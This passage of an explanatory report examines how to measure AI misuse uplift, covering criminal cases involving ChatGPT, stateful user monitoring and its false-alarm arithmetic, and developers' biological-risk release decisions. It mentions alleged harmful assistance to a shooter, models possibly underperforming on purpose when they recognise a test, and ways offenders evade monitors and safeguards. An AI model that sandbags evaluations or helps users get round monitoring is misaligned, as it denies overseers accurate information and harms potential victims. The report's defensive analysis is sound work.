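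Fraudulent applications for remote jobs are a clearer example of composition. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) described accounts that had asked for CVs, cover letters, references from invented people and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for most of these things too. A follow-up with the same title (June 2025) described attempts to produce the CVs automatically. The fraudsters also had remote-access software and were recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops for them.

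Some of the fraudsters appeared to have been hired, but OpenAI could see only a small part of the operation and wrote in June that it "cannot independently assess the success" of the schemes. It thought AI had probably made them more efficient. Their use of AI also exposed each stage of their work to OpenAI, which banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities.

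The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed the conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*. That may be true, but a model can still help someone find and apply public information. The investigation is about criminal responsibility, so it may never establish how much difference the answers made.

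The best-documented case from 2026 is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in February. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company closed it. She opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT. Victims' families and others are suing OpenAI. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), they allege that she asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying weapons, and that ChatGPT treated these as routine. No court has yet tested their account of her conversations.

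ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege ChatGPT helped her fix a problem with equipment she apparently used in the attack. This is the most specific claim of practical help in the four cases. But she already had access to weapons, and US prosecutors have charged a woman who they say advised her for months. If the allegations are accurate, many of the replies were plainly harmful on their own, so a test of single answers could have caught them.

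None of these cases shows what would have happened without the model, though investigators could sometimes narrow the possibilities. If someone had been stuck on a step for weeks and got past it an hour after receiving an answer, the answer probably helped. Investigators could also check whether an ordinary search gave the same information. But estimating uplift requires knowing how many similar people fail with a model and how many succeed without one, and neither check would show that.

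Counting the crimes that involve a chatbot doesn't solve this problem, because that number will rise as chatbots become more popular, with or without any uplift. If 60% of adults used chatbots, we would expect about 60% of offenders to have used one even if chatbots made no difference to crime.

### What incident records capture

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk either before or after. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), so outsiders learn about nearly all of them in other ways.

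The study was about disclosure, but its data also show how little incident records reveal about misuse.

| | All 9,001 incidents | The 1,901 matched incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Share that involve malicious use | 43% | 8% |

Misuse makes up a much smaller share of the matched incidents because matching requires a named company. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents (45%), no provider or deployer of the AI system is recorded. A fraud victim may know that a voice was fake without knowing whose software produced it. The matching also excludes companies that don't file with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is one of them, although the databases link it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. The 1,901 matched incidents are therefore a poor sample of misuse, and the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

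The full set of 9,001 also has gaps, because the databases depend on media coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world. Allmendinger and colleagues also kept only reports of actual harm from the largest database, which leaves out failed attempts. Among records that gave both the date the harm began and the date of the record, the median delay between the two was 117 days, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 485 days.

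Allmendinger and colleagues labelled each incident with the type of harm, who suffered it, how it arose and which organisations were involved. These labels can help a developer decide which harms to look for. They don't cover what the offender already knew, which other tools they used or what they would have done without AI.

### How stateful monitoring works

To stop harm as it builds up, a developer can't wait months for a news report. *Stateful monitoring* means examining a user's activity across sessions instead of one conversation at a time. It involves keeping a record for each user, adding evidence to it over time, and judging the record as a whole.

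In Magnet, the monitoring system that Isak and Dressman propose, experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they contain. The system permanently adds these to the user's running inventory. It flags the user once the inventory includes a set share of the components for any attack, such as three out of four.

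| Session | Components in the replies | Running inventory | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | No |
| 2 | None | A | No |
| 3 | A and C | A, C | No |
| 4 | D | A, C, D | Yes |

No session contains more than two components, so applying the same threshold to single sessions would never produce a flag. Neither a repeated component nor a harmless session adds anything to the inventory.

Magnet reads only the model's replies because users can give any reason for a request, while the replies show what they received. However, people with legitimate work, such as a security consultant who runs phishing exercises for companies, might build up the same inventory as a criminal. Isak and Dressman therefore suggest treating a user's apparent intent as a separate signal that the developer can weigh alongside the inventory.

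### Measuring detection

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another compressed a user's history to the 20 most suspicious messages and judged those together, and the third was Magnet. All three used the same language model. The usual measures for such a comparison are:

- *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are really malicious
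- *recall*, the share of malicious cases that the detector flags
- *F1*, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either is low

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Running inventory (Magnet) | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table follows from its recall and F1. Looking across sessions made a large difference, since the detector that judged each session separately missed more than half of the attacks.

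Isak and Dressman call the test set balanced, which suggests that half of the scenarios were malicious. The reported percentages exactly fit a split of 168 malicious and 168 harmless scenarios, in which the three detectors would have caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks and raised 3, 7 and 6 false alarms. Magnet's lead over the compressed history would then be only five attacks, which could easily be due to chance. A stress test that deliberately distorted users' histories gives stronger evidence for the inventory. The compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43% at the most extreme setting, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73% throughout.

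Brown and colleagues also found that a user's history helps, though their monitors were less accurate. They report results as *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. A standard safety filter that judged one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the harmless-looking parts of a divided task. Training the filter on examples of both raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for the parts of a divided task.

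They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the trained filter's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the larger Llama-3-70B's from 0.71 to 0.86. A user's history seems most useful to a model that can reason about how the prompts relate.

The buffer of suspicious prompts also helped when only a small part of a malicious user's activity was harmful. In tests where the detectors had to catch 90% of malicious cases, the results were:

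| Share of a malicious user's prompts that are harmful | Precision, prompts judged singly | Precision, user's buffer judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Even with the buffer, more than four in five of the monitor's flags were wrong. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users the monitor flagged. The precision figures also aren't comparable with Magnet's. Malicious users must have been a minority in this test, because if they had been half of the users, flagging everyone would have given 50% precision.

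The test was also unusually hard. Its "innocent" prompts came from questions about hazardous biology that commercial models answer, and its malicious prompts came from questions that those models refuse. Most real users ask neither kind of question, so they should be easier for a monitor to clear.

### One malicious user in 10,000

Precision depends on how many of the users are malicious. Magnet's six false alarms among 168 harmless scenarios are a false alarm rate of about 3.6%. If b is the share of users who are malicious, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

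share of flags that are correct = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For a service with 10,000 users, Magnet's figures give the following results.

| Malicious users | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 3,750 | 179 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 75 | 354 | 17.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 357 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75 | 357 | 0.2% |

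In the last row, the monitor flags about 476 innocent users for every malicious one it catches. The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but the last row has 9,999 innocent users for each malicious one. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3.6% to less than 0.01%.

Judging sessions separately would flag fewer innocent people than Magnet, about 179 per 10,000, but would catch only 45% of malicious users. It would flag about 400 innocent users for every malicious one, which is slightly better than Magnet's ratio, so Magnet's advantage on this measure is that it misses fewer attacks.

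The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how many users are malicious. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Six errors in 168 scenarios give a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 7.6%, or roughly 160 to 760 innocent users flagged in every 10,000.

The true rate in ordinary use could even lie outside this range. The harmless scenarios seem to have included both failed attacks and real conversations, and ordinary users should be easier to clear than failed attackers. But an inventory that never removes entries also accumulates mistakes. Suppose each harmless session has a 0.5% chance of wrongly adding a given component, and three particular components trigger a flag. An innocent user's chance of having all three rises from about 0.01% after ten sessions to about 25% after 200. A developer would need to test the monitor on people with long histories before relying on it.

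### Reviews and bans

If a developer banned every flagged user in the last row of the table, hundreds of innocent people would lose their accounts for each offender. The same flag could still justify a closer review, which would burden the user much less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour, partly to avoid disrupting everyday users.

Suppose a second automated check clears 99% of innocent users and keeps 90% of malicious ones. About 3.6 of the 357 innocent users would remain, along with 0.68 malicious ones. That is still about five innocent people for each offender, but few enough cases for a person to review. On a service with ten million users, spending ten minutes on each original flag would take about 60,000 hours. Reviewing only the flags left after the second check would take about 700.

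This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks use similar models on the same conversations and the first misclassifies the security consultant, the second probably will too. A reviewer could learn more from new evidence, for example by asking the consultant to show that a client commissioned the work.

The response should also depend on the harm and on how sure the developer is. If the monitor flags a possible weapon, the developer might immediately pause answers on that subject and leave the rest of the account working until someone has reviewed it. If it flags a possible phishing scam, the developer could often wait for the review before acting. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence than a pause or a review, and the user needs a way to appeal it. Successful appeals would reveal some of the monitor's mistakes.

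Tumbler Ridge shows how hard it can be to decide what to do after a correct flag. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators urged the company to tell the police when it closed the first account, and that it refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting them. Police already knew the shooter and had once temporarily removed guns from her home, so a warning might have led them to act. But it would not be sensible for a company to report every flag, because at the rates in the table it would send the police hundreds of innocent people's conversations for each real offender.

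A developer can estimate a monitor's precision on real users by investigating a random sample of its flags. Recall is harder to measure because the developer doesn't know about the offenders the monitor missed. To estimate it, the developer could have testers carry out safe stand-in projects on ordinary accounts and count how many the monitor catches. The testers should also record when each flag appears, since a flag that comes after the user has everything they need counts towards recall but can't prevent the harm.

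### What monitoring can't see

Both monitoring studies assume that the developer can link all of a person's sessions to one account. In Tumbler Ridge, the shooter used the service through a second account after her first was closed, although court documents say she used the same device for both. OpenAI has since said it improved its detection of repeat offenders. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, like those banks must make on their customers. These would make additional accounts harder to open, but they would also burden people who lack identity documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

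Account-level action can still work against capable groups. Brown and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers divided their work into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in 2025, partly by finding and banning the accounts involved.

Each company also sees only its own part of a person's activity. The sharing that OpenAI describes helps once somebody has identified an offender. To detect a harm that no single company can see, companies would have to share information about people they only suspect, and by Magnet's figures nearly all of those people would be innocent.

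Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a person runs on their own computer. In June 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that offenders would move to such models within a year and that companies would lose sight of them (Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*). The cases described above all involve ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because investigators can obtain conversations that a company stores, while local use may leave no record outside the offender's computer.

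Magnet also detects only the attacks that experts have listed in advance, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two. If nobody had listed tracking down a former partner, the man's questions about the small town would add nothing to his inventory. Listing it would bring back the problem of dual-use questions, because process servers and people tracing relatives would build the same inventory. Much of what he knew also came from outside the chatbot, so his inventory might never reach the threshold.

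### The cost to privacy

A stateful monitor has to keep a record of every user to find a few offenders. In the example above, 9,999 of the 10,000 people monitored have done nothing wrong. People ask chatbots about illness, debt, sex and trouble at work, and months of history can reveal things that no single conversation does. Stateful monitoring creates the same kind of risk it is meant to detect, because it combines separate, harmless pieces of information into something more sensitive.

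The designs differ in how much they need to store. Magnet's inventory is only a list of yes-or-no marks, while the buffer that Brown and colleagues tested keeps the text of up to 30 suspicious-looking prompts per user. But a fair review requires more than a list of marks. A reviewer has to read the conversations behind a flag to find out whether it is wrong, so the developer must keep those too.

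Stored conversations can also reach people outside the company. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a federal judge ruled that details of the shooter's conversations could be filed publicly. Few people would object to that, but courts could also order a company to hand over an innocent user's history, and thieves or curious employees might get hold of it.

A developer can reduce these risks by monitoring only for the most serious harms, restricting who can read the records and deleting them after a fixed time. It can also look for patterns across many users without judging any one of them. Anthropic's Clio system groups millions of conversation fragments to find coordinated abuse, although Brown and colleagues note that its developers have published no measurements of how well it does this.

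Each of these limits also lets some harm through. The Tumbler Ridge conversations allegedly went on for more than a year, so a monitor that deleted its records after 30 days would have held only a small part of them at any one time. Keeping every record for two years would preserve the whole history, but it would also preserve the records of everyone else who used the service.

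## From measured assistance to a release decision

A developer who knows how much a model helps people still has to estimate how much harm its release would add. Researchers who run a trial recruit people to attempt a task, so they learn how often people succeed but not how many would have tried on their own. The added harm depends on both numbers, and on the damage that each success does:

added harm = (attempts with AI × success rate with AI − attempts without AI × success rate without AI) × severity

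Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain crime.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| With AI, same number of attempts | 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| With AI, more attempts | 150 | 1.4% | 2.1 |

Even a perfect trial of a model's effect on the success rate would not measure how many more people the model tempts to try. Suppose that without the model, 100 people would attempt a crime and one would succeed. If the model multiplies the success rate by 1.4 and tempts another 50 people to try, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 2.1. The higher success rate alone accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.1 extra successes.

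The formula assumes that AI doesn't change severity. If every success does $1 million of damage, the model adds $1.1 million a year. If AI also doubled the damage per success, the total would rise from $1 million to $4.2 million a year, an increase of $3.2 million.

The pooled estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was also 1.4, but it can't be used directly in the formula. It was very uncertain, and it described success at one typical stand-in task, while a serious crime usually takes several steps. If a crime needed five independent steps and the model multiplied the success rate of each by 1.4, the success rate for the whole crime would rise by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. If the model helped with only one of the five, the factor would be 1.4.

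### Where attempts and severity come from

For common crimes such as fraud, police records and victim surveys give some idea of how many people try and how much harm they do. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for this, so analysts ask experts for estimates. The forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial thought that a fivefold uplift in the trial would slightly more than double the risk of a major outbreak, which suggests that they expected other obstacles to matter a lot.

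A model could change the number of attempts without changing anyone's ability. Novices in the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues were overconfident even with a model's help. Somebody who wrongly believes that a chatbot has solved the hard part may attempt the crime. A model could also deter people, if its answers show them how difficult the crime is or if they worry about leaving a record.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a distinction that biosecurity specialists have used since 2023. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices access to dual-use knowledge, while specialised biological AI models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. In the formula, raising the floor mainly affects attempts and success rates, and raising the ceiling mainly affects severity. A trial with novices therefore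 provides little evidence about whether a model raises the ceiling.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic and OpenAI don't calculate added harm like this in their system cards. Each company sets capability thresholds, judges whether a new model has crossed them, and chooses safeguards accordingly.

Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, each with its own threshold. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists needed for new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

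| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | Knowledge | 58%, against 22% for experts |
| Two long virology planning tasks, done by the model alone | Planning ability | 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80 |
| Designing harmless biological sequences and predicting their properties | Technical skill | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists |
| Ratings by experts who worked with the model | Opinions about uplift | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time |
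| Crop-protection exercise | Graded plans, with no group working without AI | Markers couldn't reliably tell specialist teams from others |

Most of this evidence concerns what the model knows or can do alone. Anthropic reports no new trial in which a comparison group worked without AI. It says it may skip such trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment.

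Mythos 5.1 reached at least Anthropic's first threshold on every automated test except the one on DNA suppliers' checks of orders. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts the scores show whether a design would work in reality.

However, Anthropic considers high scores necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2. The company based its decision largely on weaknesses that experts reported. The model rarely produced new ideas, went along with poor plans until somebody challenged it, sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

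Anthropic applies a different burden of proof to each threshold. It can't easily say with full confidence whether any model has crossed CB-1, so it assumes that this one has. For CB-2, it concluded from the reported weaknesses that the model fell short, but restricted dual-use biology research anyway. It was modestly less confident in this conclusion because the experts had generally used an earlier version without safeguards, in which the weaknesses may have been more pronounced. For the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

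An invented example shows why a developer might add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model adds the 1.1 successes a year from the first table, and an 80% chance that it adds none. The expected addition is 0.22 successes a year, and safeguards that stopped 80% of them would prevent about 0.18. If each success is a scam that costs its victim $1,000, the safeguards would save about $180 a year, which is probably less than the useful answers they block are worth. For attacks that each do $1 billion of damage, the same safeguards would save about $180 million a year.

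An independent review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how much the decision depends on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. Replacing one person on a panel this small and divided could change the result considerably.

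The reviewers also suspected that the sequence-design test understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. With more resources, the model's average might have exceeded the best human score, the second threshold Anthropic had set for this test. That probably would not have changed the decision, because Anthropic was already discounting high scores.

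The objection about outside checking is more serious. Outside testers examined Mythos 5.1's autonomy before release, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Other researchers can't repeat a judgement based on unpublished expert reports the way they can repeat an exam, so a second group with access to those reports would add more than another exam would.

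### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.2

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) explains that a model rated High for biology can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied this rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The rating was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

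A High rating does not prevent a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards intended to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model with that rating. The word "sufficiently" does not specify how much risk may remain.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models in the GPT-6.2 family meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests it uses for the High level from those for the Critical level, and adds a group of "informational" assessments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the newer tests:

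- Bio-Probe tests scientific judgement. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support it. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised them.
- EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. Graders score the accuracy of a method separately from its novelty.
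- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete without help. It has to modify three harmless organisms, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The work includes designing the experiment, operating instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data.

The simulated project comes closest to measuring an outcome, because the model has to carry the work through instead of describing it. But it has no human participants or comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. The simulation also provides an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most offenders don't have. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning, so the test can show progress between models but has no set consequence for a release.

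In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. The experts found it weak at combining known ideas into new threats. Their finding is an opinion about the model's output, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI withheld the details as potentially dangerous.

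Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 has reached the Critical level but isn't confident. Scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can hide what it knows. Mowshowitz worries that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, and OpenAI had reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

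Unlike Anthropic's decision, this one drew on an outside biological assessment. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a virology exam on which experts average 22%. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help customers can get from it.

SecureBio's most important finding came from an output-level test. It tested an early version of the model with the filters off, leaving only the model's refusal training. That version refused about 2% of requests on one high-risk task, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but someone who got past the filters would have met little resistance from the early version. SecureBio had 18 days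 between first access and its final report, enough time to find this kind of fault but not to run a long trial with people.

### When an agent carries out the steps

In the trials with people, novices had to understand a model's advice and act on it. An agent that runs programs and operates equipment takes over part of this work, so the outcome depends less on the user's misunderstandings and more on the agent's mistakes.

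Researchers already use agents this way for harmless experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and a commercial automated laboratory carried them out. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The laboratory returned the data to GPT-5, which analysed them and planned the next round.

In *Nature* in 2026, scientists in Shanghai described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that the experiments still require human expertise, though the person making the request no longer has to supply it. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The scientists did not test whether novices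 could do dangerous work there or measure how much the laboratory would help them.

If automated laboratories become common, hands-on skill could matter less and access to a facility more. A trial in which novices work at a bench would miss this change. Researchers could instead have novices request a safe experiment from an automated laboratory, giving one group an AI agent and the other the laboratory's ordinary ordering system.

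Agents can also work on biological software. Righetti and colleagues describe a small test, without a control group, in which one of them, an AI engineer with no biology experience, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in a biological AI model over a weekend. They think the resulting risk is low because better models are already public. But the test suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a safeguard that works only because removing it takes specialist programming skills.

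Some developers publish a description of a biological tool but withhold the tool itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains why the institute tests whether agents can recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, withholding a tool protects less than its developer expects. SecureBio ran this test on GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and reports strong results, in some cases better than the published tool's.

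Agents can also increase the number of attempts in the risk formula, because one person can run many agents at once. If a fraudster's agents make 50 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of working, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. A study that measured one attempt per person would miss this increase in risk.

Agents give the company that runs them more to observe than chatbots do, because the company can't see what happens after a chatbot user closes the conversation. An agent's commands leave a record on the company's servers, and a monitor can stop a task halfway through.

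### What published evaluations leave out

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about such tests. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg regard a low score on these sets as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score very hard to interpret.

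They also found many descriptions too vague to assess. For one planning trial, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk, and that people with only the internet had scored 25%. A fivefold improvement on that score would be 125%, but Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

Their other main criticism is that the tests left out physical obstacles. Written tests don't measure hands-on skill, and they barely cover whether someone could get into a well-equipped laboratory or build one without attracting attention. People who doubt that chatbots will lead to biological attacks often give these two reasons, so the tests were unlikely to change their minds.

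The first of developers' two main answers is that full publication could help attackers. This is a convincing reason to withhold the ideas that OpenAI's two pandemic experts tried to elicit, but less so for the range of a scoring scale or the identity of the testers. Ho and Berg doubt that secrecy explains all the missing details. A developer could also show the sensitive material to an outside group and let that group publish a verdict.

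The second answer is that realistic trials take too long. In 2025, Anthropic said it was unsure how measured uplift translates into real-world uplift. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates and had funded longer studies of hands-on skill. Ho and Berg suggest running larger trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. The results would still go out of date quickly, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had misled people in an earlier trial.

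That trial has since partly addressed the criticism about hands-on skill. Whether people could get access to a laboratory remains largely untested, because the trial's staff supplied one and OpenAI's simulation assumes one. Despite these gaps, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

### Four ways to respond

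If harmless answers contribute to a serious harm, a developer can refuse more questions, verify users or monitor accounts. Somebody else can also guard a later step that the offender can't easily avoid, such as ordering materials. If 10,000 people ask dual-use questions about a subject and 200 of them later order materials for their work, checking the orders would affect far fewer people than refusing the questions.

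| Response | Who bears the cost | What it costs them | How an offender might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse more | All 10,000 | Missing or weaker answers | Ask another model, or ask more innocent questions |
| Verify users | Everyone who wants full access | Paperwork, delay and sometimes exclusion | Use a colleague's access or an open-weight model |
| Monitor accounts | All 10,000 | Privacy, and the risk of a wrongful flag | Spread questions over several services |
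| Check orders | The 200 who place one | Extra checks and delayed deliveries | Find a supplier that doesn't check |

A developer can quickly make a model refuse more requests, but people whose work is closest to the harm then lose the most useful answers. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused Anthropic's service to switch to a weaker model. Stricter refusals also do little about composition, since the offender can choose questions that look even more ordinary.

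Verifying users lets a developer keep answering people with a good reason to ask. OpenAI limits its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes trust-based access for the next version too. Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences. A university laboratory can pass these checks easily enough, but they may shut out students, independent researchers and people in countries where institutions are harder to verify. They also don't stop a verified scientist with bad intentions.

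Monitoring leaves most conversations uninterrupted, but at realistic rates of misuse a monitor may flag hundreds of innocent people for each offender. Users also give up some privacy. According to Mowshowitz, people who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

For biological weapons, the later step could be an order for synthetic DNA. A supplier can check the order and the customer without knowing which chatbots the customer used or how they phrased their questions. Righetti and colleagues recommend making these checks mandatory because they are harder for coding agents to get around than digital safeguards. The checks would mean questions and delays for honest researchers whose orders resemble something dangerous, but they wouldn't affect people who only want to learn.

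Order checks work only if nearly all suppliers take part, and developers already test whether models could help people evade them. Automated laboratories could add another check. In the GPT-5 project, OpenAI had software confirm before each run that the equipment could physically carry out the experiment. A laboratory could add a separate safety check at that point.

Combining safeguards stops more offenders but also blocks more honest users. If each of three independent safeguards misses 30% of offenders, all three together miss 2.7%. If each also wrongly blocks 5% of honest users, about 14% of them are blocked at least once. The safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent, so protection would probably be weaker than this.

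The best combination depends on the harm. For the gravest biological risks, verified access and order checks seem better than broadening refusals further, because people can still get answers to ordinary questions. Phishing involves no order to check, but banks can delay suspicious payments. Identity checks would do little to stop the man searching for his former partner, since he is an ordinary customer with a real name. Letting people at risk keep their addresses out of public records would remove one of the clues he needs. This would make process servers' work harder but wouldn't affect tourists or house-hunters.

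### Reading a claim of "no meaningful uplift"

Developers often summarise their evidence in a phrase. For instance, Anthropic described the uplift that Claude Sonnet 5 gives to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited", and noted some uncertainty. A reader who meets this kind of claim should ask:

- Compared with what? A model can add almost nothing to its predecessor and still add a great deal to a search engine.
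- For whom? A result for students with an afternoon doesn't cover specialists with six months.
- What counted as success? An exam, a written plan and finished laboratory work can give different answers about the same model.
- How large an effect could the study have missed? The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant difference but could not rule out a doubling.
- How much uplift would have been "meaningful", and did the developer choose that figure before seeing the results?
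- Were the safeguards on? If so, the claim may stop being true after a new jailbreak.
- Which model did people use, and did it work as an adviser or as an agent?
- Has anyone outside the company seen the evidence, including the parts it can't publish?
- Does the claim cover attempts and severity, or only the success rate? In the example at the start of this section, a trial would accurately report a rise of 0.4 percentage points, while the number of successful crimes more than doubled.
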